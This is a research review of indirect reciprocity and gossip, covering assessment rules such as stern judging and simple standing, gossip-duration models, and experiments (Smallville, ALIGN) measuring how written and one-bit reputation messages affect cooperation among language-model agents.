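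Other rules spread disagreement less. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreement about the recipient can't affect how observers judge the donor. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, point out that reputations under image scoring therefore develop the same way whether they are public or private. This explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule lost so little in the simulations. Under simple standing, every observer judges anyone who helps to be good, so each act of help ends any dispute about the donor. Observers who disagree about a recipient can come to disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses to help.

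Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, plotted the opinions that 100 simulated agents held of each other when errors were frequent. Each row of the grid shows one agent's opinions of the others, and each column shows the others' opinions of one agent. Under simple standing and image scoring, the grid has vertical stripes, which means that some agents have a good reputation with most observers while others have one with only a few.

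Populations with the same average reputation can differ in how much their members agree. Krellner and Han give the example of a population in which 60% of all opinions are good. If opinions are independent, two observers agree about a third agent with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. But if everyone considers the same 60% of agents good and the other 40% bad, observers always agree. In simulations of 171 strategies, Krellner and Han found that some rules keep agreement high even when everybody judges privately.

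### Why a donor needs to know what others think

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) traces the difference between public and private reputation to a single quantity, the correlation between agents' opinions. Here h is the probability that a random agent considers another good, and h_G is the probability that one agent considers a third good given that a second agent does. h_G equals h when opinions are independent and 1 when reputations are public.

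Suppose A must decide whether to help B, and C will judge the decision. C's verdict may depend on what C thinks of B. If opinions are independent, A cannot infer C's opinion of B from its own. Helping B is then equally likely to win C's approval whether A thinks B is good or bad, so A does best either to help everyone or to help no one. From the donor's point of view, every assessment rule works like image scoring, and punishing a defector by refusing help harms the donor's reputation as much as refusing anyone else.

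Murase and Hilbe prove that when agents form their opinions independently, no single cooperative norm can be evolutionarily stable. Such a norm can be at most neutrally stable, meaning that newcomers with another strategy do equally well and can drift in. The proof doesn't cover populations that mix several strategies, and earlier models suggest that agents who follow simple standing can coexist with agents who always help.

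How much correlation is needed depends on the rule. Take stern judging, and suppose A thinks B is good. If C agrees, helping B improves A's chance of C's approval by 1 − 2μ, where μ is the probability that C records the wrong verdict. If C disagrees, helping reduces it by the same amount. Helping is therefore worthwhile when

b(1 − 2μ)(2h_G − 1) > c.

For b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, h_G must exceed about 0.60. Under stern judging, h_G falls to 0.5 when everyone watches every act but nobody talks, so no benefit is large enough to meet the condition.

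Simple standing fails in a less obvious way. When everyone watches every act and errors are rare, opinions under this rule are highly correlated (h_G is about 0.98). Yet Murase and Hilbe find that cooperation is stable only if the benefit b is between about one and two times the cost c. The high figure mostly reflects agreement about good agents. In the rare case where A thinks B is bad, there is only an even chance that C agrees. Helping B costs c, but it improves A's standing with the half of observers who think B is good, which is worth about b/2. If b is more than 2c, A gains by helping agents it believes are bad, and the threat of refusal disappears. In the donation-game examples, b = 5 and c = 1, so agents would need another way to agree about who is bad.

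### Copying another agent's verdict

Gossip is one such way, and Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much of it is enough. In their model, every agent plays the donation game with every other. Each observer then judges each donor on one act chosen at random, so two observers may judge the same donor on acts toward different recipients. A period of gossip follows. In each round, for each subject of gossip, every agent picks a peer at random and adopts that peer's opinion of the subject, good or bad. The agents then play, observe and gossip again until reputations settle.

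If there are N agents and T rounds of gossip, the gossip duration is τ = T/N. Each period of gossip multiplies the probability that two agents disagree by e^(−τ). At τ = 0, nobody gossips and reputations are private. As τ goes to infinity, disagreement disappears and reputations become public. Pires and colleagues took their private and public conditions from these two limits.

Kawakatsu and colleagues also consider gossip from a single source, an agent chosen at random each period. Every other agent consults the source about a given subject with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own view. Two agents both consult the source with probability Q², and then they are sure to agree, so this gossip multiplies the level of disagreement by 1 − Q². The two kinds of gossip are mathematically equivalent when τ = −ln(1 − Q²).

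The next table shows the results of their equations for a population in which everyone follows stern judging and helps those they consider good. Observers record the wrong verdict 2% of the time, and 2% of attempts to help fail.

| Gossip duration τ | Rounds among 100 agents | Equivalent chance of consulting a single source | Share of opinions that are good | Chance that two agents agree about a third |
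|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (private) | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.118 | 12 | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 57% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| ∞ (public) | no limit | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The second row is the critical duration τ* for b/c = 5. Below it, agents that always help or always refuse can spread through the population. Above it, they can't. Kawakatsu and colleagues derive the formula

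τ* = ln{ [2 − β/(β − 1/(2(1 − u_a)))] × β/(β − β*) },

where β is the ratio b/c, u_a is the probability of recording the wrong verdict and u_e is the probability that an attempt to help fails. The term β* = 1/[(1 − 2u_a)(1 − u_e)] is the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio that works even with public reputations. With both error rates at 0.02, β* is 1.063. For β = 5, the expression in square brackets is 0.886 and the fraction after it is 1.270. Their product is 1.126, and its natural logarithm is 0.118.

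So among 100 agents, either 12 rounds of gossip between periods of observation or a one-in-three chance of asking a common source is enough. More gossip is needed when cooperation is less profitable. At the same error rates, τ* rises to 0.34 if the benefit is twice the cost and to 0.82 if it is 1.2 times the cost. As β approaches β*, no amount of gossip is enough.

At the threshold τ*, only 56% of opinions are good, so donors still refuse in about 45% of cases. Cooperation approaches the level it reaches with public reputations only when agents gossip several times as much. Universal refusal also remains stable, no matter how long agents gossip.

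Gossip also doesn't make opinions more accurate. Agents in this model copy one another at random, regardless of who saw what, so the probability that everyone ends up thinking well of a subject equals the share of agents who thought well of it when the gossip began. If D is the only one of 100 agents to misjudge A, endless gossip has a 1% chance of leading everyone to share D's mistake. The consensus is still useful, because a donor that shares its audience's opinions, right or wrong, knows whom it can refuse without being blamed.

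### What later models add

Murase and Hilbe derived the same critical duration, τ*, from their own equations. They also showed that when gossip lasts longer than τ*, no agent can gain by switching to any other action rule. The original model considered only two rival strategies, whereas this result covers all of them, including rules that help at random with some probability. Murase and Hilbe did not examine agents that differ in how they judge others.

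Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, replaced copying with averaging. Opinions and acts of help in their model can take any value from 0 to 1, and agents pool their opinions into a common score. Stern judging fails in this model even when everyone agrees. If everyone rates everyone else at 0.9 and so gives 0.9 of full help, the continuous version of stern judging assigns donors a score of only 0.82, because it marks them down both for withholding some help from a mostly good recipient and for helping a recipient who is slightly bad. The score drops to about 0.70 in the next round and continues to fall towards 0.5. Under simple standing, the same start gives 0.91, and opinions recover. Mun and colleagues find that only four of the leading eight can withstand errors in judgement, namely those that approve when a good agent helps a bad one.

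Gossip therefore makes stern judging work if agents copy a verdict of good or bad, but not if they average graded scores. This could matter for AI agents because many reputation systems report an average rating.

Even when everyone agrees on reputations, a group can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. Morsky and colleagues prove that, for the four rules in the earlier table and one other, reputations in two-player games converge to a single stable level, whatever level they started from. But Wei and colleagues find that, in groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations of norm and strategy that support cooperation well have a tipping point. If too few agents are in good standing, a bad agent rarely meets the mix of group members it needs to regain good standing, and almost everyone ends up bad. This happens only when observers wrongly condemn much more often than they wrongly approve.

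Private disagreement has remedies other than gossip. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that consulting a single source has the same mathematical effect as a kind of empathy, in which observers sometimes judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Observers can also collect more evidence before they judge. According to Lab Manager, Plotkin's group later showed that looking at several of a person's actions and forgiving some bad ones is enough to sustain cooperation, a method the group calls "look twice, forgive once".

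### Agreement about an agent without agreement about a rule

A listener that copies a verdict keeps its own rule for judging others. Kawakatsu and colleagues also give all their agents the same rule from the start, so their model can show that gossip brings opinions together, but not that it aligns norms.

Suppose instead that half the agents in a market judge as Llama 3.3 70B did and half as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. When A refuses to help E, a known cheat, most of the Llama agents approve and most of the Haiku agents do not. If everyone then consults a single source, they will all agree about A, but their judgement will depend largely on which model the source runs on. If F refuses to help E the next day and a different agent is the source, F may get the opposite reputation for the same conduct. Although the agents would all agree on both days, one trying to keep a good reputation still would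 not know whether to refuse to help a cheat.

Long rounds of gossip between peers would have much the same effect. The agents would all come to agree on each case, but they would disagree again on the next case of the same kind, because none of them would have changed the rule it judges by. They would have to gossip about every disputed act for as long as the market lasted.

Pooling opinions may make it easier for assessment rules to diverge. Mun and colleagues introduced a few agents with a slightly different assessment rule into a population that follows one of their four robust norms. When agents average their opinions, the newcomers do as well as everyone else, so selection does not remove them. This result holds only for small differences in the rule, but it suggests that a population could agree about all its members while its rules slowly diverged.

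None of these models lets agents infer a witness's rule from its verdicts. To learn the rule from one-word verdicts, a listener would also need to know what the subject did and to whom.

### Norms that agents state in conversation

Language-model agents can tell each other rules directly. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built a system for this and tested it in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants plan their days, move about and talk. They ran ten agents using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", which started with their own norms and an interest in spreading them. The other seven had various preferences, such as smoking in public or talking loudly, but no stored norms.

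A norm here is a sentence such as "no smoking indoors", stored with a score for its importance and a label that says whether it describes what people usually do or what they ought to do. It can spread when an agent that holds it sees another agent break it and starts a conversation about the violation. Afterward, the software prompts the listener to identify any norm that came up. The software then checks that the norm matches what the speaker said, has the right label, and neither duplicates nor conflicts with a norm the listener already has. If the norm passes, the software stores it and includes it in the prompts the listener uses to plan later actions. Agents can also pick up norms by watching others.

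In one case, an agent named Carlos Gomez, a habitual smoker, lit a cigarette in a café at 9:00. Another agent told him about the harm smoking did, and he apologised and put it out. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and a norm entrepreneur told him that the café prohibited smoking. The norm entered his database at 9:17. The next day he followed it, and he reminded a third agent, Sam, of it when he noticed Sam smoking.

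In his remark to Sam, Carlos applied a general rule to a new person and a new act, rather than simply accepting someone's opinion of Sam. He had learned the rule from what others said to him. Models in which agents copy verdicts can't provide this sort of evidence.

Ren and colleagues ran the simulation five times, for two simulated days each. By the end, all ten agents had adopted and were following the norms against indoor smoking and noise in public. A norm of tipping after meals also emerged in every run, though more slowly. Conflicts rose at first, as the agents discovered their differences, and then almost disappeared.

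The smoking result may largely reflect the underlying models' training data, which contain many statements that people shouldn't smoke indoors. Tipping is a better test, because five agents initially favoured it and five opposed it. But two of the three norm entrepreneurs were in favour, so the outcome may reflect who did the persuading. The software also contributed much to the results by prompting agents to look for norms in what they heard and to plan with those norms in mind. Because it rejects any norm that conflicts with a stored one, it is better suited to giving agents their first rule than to changing a rule they already hold. It would therefore be less suited to reconciling agents running on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which hold opposing views on refusing a cheat.

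In these conversations, agents also rebuked offenders directly rather than gossiping about them. Ren and colleagues did not include reputation in their system, but they name it as a possible addition. Their agents did not have to decide whether to help a stranger based on someone else's report, and they did not risk losing future help by ignoring a norm.

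## Written gossip among language-model agents: the ALIGN experiments

Zhu and colleagues presented the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network (ALIGN) at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In ALIGN, language-model agents describe and judge one another in public messages. In the games these agents play, unlike in Smallville, criticism of an agent may lead others to withhold help from it later.

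### How a round works

In the donation game, each meeting goes as follows.

1. The software pairs two agents that have not met before and makes one the donor (the actor) and the other the recipient (the witness).
2. The donor reads its prompt, which includes the public log, and chooses to cooperate or defect.
3. The recipient sees the choice, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of under 150 words in that tone, which goes into the log.
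4. Both agents write a reflection on how to improve their payoffs. The software stores it in their private memories, together with the action, the message and the payoff.

The tone partly determines whether a message contains a judgement. Zhu and colleagues' neutral sample is an act report, in which the witness writes only that Agent A cooperated: "they paid 1, I received 5". Their sample complaint first describes the act, "Agent A chose not to help. I ended up with nothing", and then judges it by calling it "disappointing". The sample criticism also warns others to be wary of the agent.

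None of the example messages from the actual runs mentions the recipient's own record. One agent, Luke, criticises another, Max, for "repeated defection" but does not mention his own history. To find out whether Max was punishing Luke, a reader has to look Luke up in the log, which every prompt contains in full. For larger populations, Zhu and colleagues suggest storing the log elsewhere and retrieving only messages relevant to the current partner. If that meant only messages about the partner, the agent would no longer see the records of those the partner had refused, so it could not tell a justified refusal from cheating.

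### What the agents knew

The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and includes no instruction to cooperate. It does include a statement to donors that the recipient's message may affect how others treat them, and recipients are instructed to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. The prompt defines the five tones but not which acts deserve them, so the model has to supply the assessment rule.

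The main runs also included a hint about equilibrium reasoning. Agents were to work backwards from the last round if the game had a known end, and otherwise to check whether departing from their plan just once would raise their total payoff.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, each in five runs per game. In the donation game, nine agents played 36 rounds. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so every pair met once, and each agent was the donor four times and the recipient four times. In the "endless" version, agents read in the prompt that the rounds would continue indefinitely, but the software still stopped after 36. An agent that counted the names in the log could have noticed that new partners would soon run out.

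The second game is a two-way version, in which both players decide at the same time whether to pay 1 so that the other gains 5. Five agents played it for ten rounds, again meeting each partner once, so each agent made four decisions.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

The table gives the cooperation ratio in the endless versions at γ = 0.99. In the runs without gossip, the prompt told agents that nobody would hear about their actions.

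| Model | Donation game, no gossip | Donation game, gossip | Two-way game, no gossip | Two-way game, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
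| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Six of the eight models never helped in either game without gossip, but every model helped more with it. The average rate of helping across the models rose from about 6% to 86% in the donation game and from 12% to 65% in the two-way game.

Some of these averages don't describe a typical run. The standard errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 in the donation game, 0.22 and 0.24, are close to the maximum possible for five values between 0 and 1. Some of their populations must therefore have cooperated almost completely and others hardly at all. This fits the theory, in which universal refusal remains an equilibrium even with gossip. In so short a game, a few early refusals may decide the outcome.

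LLaMA 4 Maverick dropped from 0.94 in the donation game to 0.17 in the two-way game, and the incentives do not explain the drop. Helping has the same cost and benefit in both games and is worthwhile above the same threshold, γ = 0.2. But the prompt calls the two-way game a "prisoner's dilemma", and that name may have led the model to draw on a great deal of text about defecting. The smaller population and the simultaneous choices are other possible reasons. Zhu and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

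### Investments and a market

In the investment game, an investor sends any part of its resources to a responder. The amount triples on the way, and the responder returns as much as it likes. Each agent then posts a message about the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70% of its resources with gossip. Its responders returned 47% of what they received, more than the one third needed to repay the investor. o4-mini invested nothing without gossip and 32% with it.

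Gossip had little effect on some of the other models. Kimi-K2 invested nothing in either condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's investment fell from 1% to 0%. Qwen3's rose from 1% to 15%, but the standard error is also 15%. With five runs, the mean equals its standard error when only one run has any investment.

The market has six sellers and six buyers, and the reported returns imply that each agent traded six times. In each trade, the seller chooses high or low quality. The buyer chooses a customised product for 3 units, a standard one for 1 unit, or nothing, and then posts a review of the seller. High quality costs the seller 1 unit more, whatever the buyer does. The buyer does better with the customised product only if the quality is high. A standard purchase at low quality gives each side 1 unit, while a customised purchase at high quality gives the seller 2 and the buyer 3.

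Among DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents, gossip raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. At the other extreme, GPT-4o Mini sellers offered high quality only 13% of the time even with gossip, and buyers never chose the customised product.

Gossip also raised buyers' earnings with every model but lowered sellers' earnings with four of the eight. With gossip, Kimi-K2's sellers supplied high quality 99% of the time, but its buyers rewarded their good reputations by choosing the customised product in only 38% of cases. The sellers' average payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76 a round, while the buyers' rose from 1.17 to 2.33.

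### Whether the agents follow incentives

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, help when doing so benefits them and refuse when it doesn't, whereas some chat models help regardless. They tested this by varying the discount factor in the donation game with gossip. In the table, the four models they class as chat models come first.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
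|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At γ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, a self-interested donor should always refuse. Above the threshold, it may help or refuse, depending on what it expects of others. At γ = 0.5, a donor gains from helping only if at least 40% of donors reward it, compared with just over 20% at γ = 0.99. Qwen3's lower ratio at 0.5 could therefore reflect doubt about the other agents rather than a mistake.

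GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of a model helping regardless of the conditions. It always helped at γ = 0.1 and helped 96% of the time in a donation game with gossip and a known last round. It also helped 91% of the time in the endless two-way game without gossip, where its partners could not learn what it had done before. In the same three situations, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini refused at least 98% of the time.

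The other models fit the division between reasoning and chat models less clearly. Kimi-K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, helped in half of its decisions at γ = 0.1. In the market, o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time even without gossip, when low quality would have earned it more and no later buyer would have known.

The best comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Reasoner, which are the same model with reasoning off and on. Both refused to cooperate every time when there was no gossip, and again in the donation game with a known last round. With reasoning on, the model refused more consistently at γ = 0.1 and cooperated 100% of the time in the two-way game, compared with 68% with reasoning off. So reasoning made this model follow its incentives more closely, but the chat version already followed most of them.

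The agents' written justifications give some idea of how they reached their decisions. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner put the value of cooperating at about 2 and that of defecting at about −0.333. The first figure is correct for an endless game. The second matches

−γ²/(1 − γ²) = −0.25/0.75,

which is the payoff of a donor that refuses once, never receives help again, and yet goes on helping at every later turn. A self-interested donor would stop helping and get 0. The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' own proof contains the same slip, and in neither place does it change the conclusion that helping pays more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the example they give, chose to defect because it would not meet the same partner again. It overlooked the fact that its later partners would read about what it did.

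### The tones they chose

In the donation game, witnesses nearly always praised donors who helped. Zhu and colleagues report that praise made up 98% of chat models' messages about these donors and 99% of reasoning models' messages. In the two-way game, the figures were 76% and 85%.

Refusals drew a more mixed response. In the donation game, about three quarters of the reasoning models' messages about refusals were criticism, while 77% of the chat models' were neutral. In the two-way game, 43% of the reasoning models' messages about refusals and 38% of the chat models' were mocking, complaining or critical. The rest were neutral or praising, and the breakdown implies that chat models praised at least 19% of refusals and reasoning models at least 9%.

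Zhu and colleagues take the difference in the donation game as a sign that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter defection. But going by the cooperation ratios, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about three quarters of the chat models' refusals, and Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 made nearly all of the reasoning models' refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never refused anyone in these runs, so it had nothing to criticise. The comparison is therefore mainly between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the two reasoning models that cooperated least.

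In the two-way game, a witness that writes about a refusal has often refused too, which may make it less inclined to criticise. It might also consider the refusal justified. The published percentages cannot separate these possibilities because they are not broken down by the reputation of the agent refused.

The ALIGN experiments are limited as a test of whether gossip aligns norms. Zhu and colleagues write that evaluative messages help the community "share and align on expectations about acceptable behavior", but each population ran on a single model, so its members may have judged alike before anyone posted a message. Also, when everyone in a population helps, their behavior doesn't reveal what rule they use to judge each other. A better test would mix models that disagree about whether it is acceptable to refuse to help a defector, then check whether gossip changes how they judge new cases.

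The main results also do not show that the judgement in a message matters, because agents received both a report of the act and a judgement of it in the runs with gossip, and neither in the runs without it. A direct test would have allowed only the neutral tone. Zhu and colleagues instead replaced the messages with one-bit signals, which can also convey approval or disapproval.

### Without hints or reflection

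Zhu and colleagues ran two further tests, one without the hints about equilibrium reasoning and the other, only in the donation game, without the reflections stored in memory. The figures below are for endless games with gossip.

| Model | Donation game, full system | Donation game, no hints | Donation game, no reflection | Two-way game, full system | Two-way game, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
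| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

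The hints made no significant difference to DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, o4-mini and GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated at least 93% of the time with or without them. The ALIGN paper concludes that this is true in general, but Kimi-K2's cooperation in the two-way game fell from 70% to 14% with the hints, far more than the variation between runs would explain. LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation fell from 94% to 58% in the donation game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 60% to 91%. Chance may account for much of Gemini's rise, since its runs with hints differed so widely.

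Removing reflection had an even larger effect on some models. Without it, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 never cooperated, although their agents could still read the gossip, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 98% of the time. Zhu and colleagues attribute the results for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 to weaker reasoning abilities, even though they list both as reasoning models in their main comparison. If Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 don't count as reasoning models, the evidence that such models follow incentives comes from only two other models, though the pattern in those is much clearer.

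Gossip is still the best explanation for the overall rise in cooperation, because DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini never helped without it and nearly always helped with it, whatever else the experimenters removed. For Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, gossip was not enough without reflection.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human gossip and about these games. An agent that praises a donor and later helps it may therefore be following a norm its population developed, or repeating what it learned in training.

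Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made this objection to a different experiment, the naming game, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. In the game, pairs of agents each choose a name from a list and earn points if their choices match. After many meetings, the population tends to settle on one name. Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised the set-up. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly said that the best move after a match was to repeat the name. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end.

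The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising the game doesn't explain what the population did. They asked the models if their game involved one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. If agents had stuck with their first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have reached agreement. In some populations of Llama 3.1 70B, the agents also switched from a name they had already agreed on to another.

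This defence doesn't apply well to ALIGN. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game because no name is better than another, so an agent cannot use prior knowledge to pick one. They accept that training data pose more of a problem in games with a clearly best strategy. When they informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

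The donation game has a well-known analysis, and ALIGN's prompts make the game easy to recognise. They name it, label the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and in the main runs mention subgame perfect equilibrium. Wei and colleagues had called the actions X and Y to avoid such cues. A model that had only learned the textbook answer would defect without gossip, when the last round was known, and at γ = 0.1, but cooperate at γ = 0.99. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini did almost exactly this, so their results don't show whether they reasoned about the incentives or recalled the answer. The tests without hints don't show this either, because they kept the names of the game and the actions.

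Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the part of the objection that concerns gossip. They write that the cooperation may partly depend on assumptions about reputation, punishment, politeness and norm violation that the models acquired in training. They propose studying agents that have to learn for themselves what gossip means, for example through reinforcement learning.

The objection matters less for practical purposes than for the claim that gossip produces norms. Agents in a real market would have read the same texts, and it would be useful if that helped them understand a warning about a dishonest seller. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for a norm that do not depend on how the agents think. Behaviour in the population must become more uniform. That behaviour must depend on the agents' ability to reward or punish one another, now or in the past.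 And populations that start in similar conditions must be able to settle on different behaviour.

They do not discuss ALIGN, but its results partly address each test. Most of the populations that could gossip cooperated consistently, which meets the first. The second is harder to judge. Cooperation disappeared without gossip in six models, but those agents knew from the start that nobody would hear about their actions. It would be more informative to remove gossip from a population that was already cooperating. GPT-4o Mini's 91% cooperation rate in the two-way game without gossip looks like a habit from training that no agent in the population was enforcing.

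DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the most cooperative model, does worst on the third test because it reached full cooperation in every run at γ = 0.99. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium at that value, but Anagnou and Salge count only outcomes that populations actually reach from similar starting conditions. By that standard, DeepSeek's cooperation is not a norm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 come closer to qualifying because some of their runs ended in cooperation and others did not.

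Anagnou and Salge also distinguish between stakes that the experimenter writes into the prompt and stakes that come from a model's training, such as a tendency to agree with a group. ALIGN's stakes are of the first kind, because the prompt gives agents a payoff and tells them to maximise it. Agents in use often have no numerical payoff. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to help the supplier's agent. How much a bad review would matter to such an agent depends on its training as well as its instructions, and can't be inferred from ALIGN's payoffs.

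## One-bit signals compared with written messages

In theory, full cooperation is an equilibrium even if each report is only "good" or "bad", as long as recipients issue these verdicts publicly and take their own standing into account. But that model assumes that everyone knows what the verdicts mean and which acts deserve them. Written messages might help agents that start without this knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the messages in ALIGN's donation game with a single digit, 0 or 1.

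### Replacing the message with a digit

The recipient still saw whether the donor had helped and still published a report that everyone could read. In one version, the agents received no explanation of the digits. In the other, they all read that 1 was positive and approving and that 0 was negative or a warning. The second version gave them a shared convention, because each agent knew the code and knew that the others knew it. The table gives the cooperation ratio in endless games at γ = 0.99, with the standard error over five runs.

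| Model | One bit, no convention | One bit, shared convention | Written gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0.47 ± 0.20 | 0.60 ± 0.22 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |
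| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.14 | 0.69 ± 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The convention raised average cooperation by 34 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Cooperation rose most for o4-mini, from 20% to 99%, and LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 10% to 81%.

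Even unexplained digits somewhat raised cooperation, which averaged only about 6% without gossip. The two DeepSeek versions never helped without gossip, but helped in more than 80% of decisions when recipients could send a 0 or a 1. They may have guessed what the digits meant, because the text that models learn from often uses 1 for good and 0 for bad.

### How much the words added

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "binary signals cannot fully substitute for natural-language gossip", citing four models that cooperated less with the explained digit than with text: LLaMA 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3. The other four cooperated at least as much with the digit, averaging almost 100% compared with 98% for text. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat showed the clearest difference between the two formats of any single model, rising from 94% with text to 100% with the digit.

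The next table shows how much cooperation changed in the other four models, in percentage points. It also shows what happened when Zhu and colleagues kept the written gossip but removed either the hints about equilibrium reasoning or the stored reflections.

| Model | Digit instead of text | Standard error of that change | Text, no hints | Text, no reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | −13 | 12 | −36 | +6 |
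| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −13 | 30 | +31 | +38 |
| Kimi-K2 | −17 | 16 | −27 | −73 |
| Qwen3-235B | −33 | 28 | 0 | −69 |

None of the four falls is much larger than its standard error. They average 19 points, with a standard error of 11, but this overstates the evidence because it leaves out the models that showed no fall. Across all eight models, text beat the digit by 8.5 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so written gossip may have helped a little or not at all. An 80% chance of detecting falls of the reported size would require roughly 30 to 40 runs per format for three of these models, and about 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

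These models also seem sensitive to almost any change in their instructions. Removing Kimi-K2's reflections reduced its cooperation far more than removing written gossip did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when it had less to read. Their lower scores with the digit are therefore weak evidence that written messages convey something a one-bit signal can't.

If the falls are real, one possible reason is that recipients often use written messages to explain the strategy as well as report the act. In one of ALIGN's sample messages, the recipient says that others must criticise refusals to discourage exploitation. A model that does not work this out unaided would read the argument many times in the log. Experimenters could test this by putting the same explanation in the prompt once and letting recipients send only digits.

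Zhu and colleagues' claim that gossip works without a hand-designed convention is better supported. Text produced twice as much cooperation as the unexplained digit, and the difference is more than seven times its standard error. But even the written condition relied partly on a hand-designed convention, because its prompt told witnesses what each of the five tones meant, for example that praise expresses a positive evaluation. It would be useful to test sending only the name of the tone, which would carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

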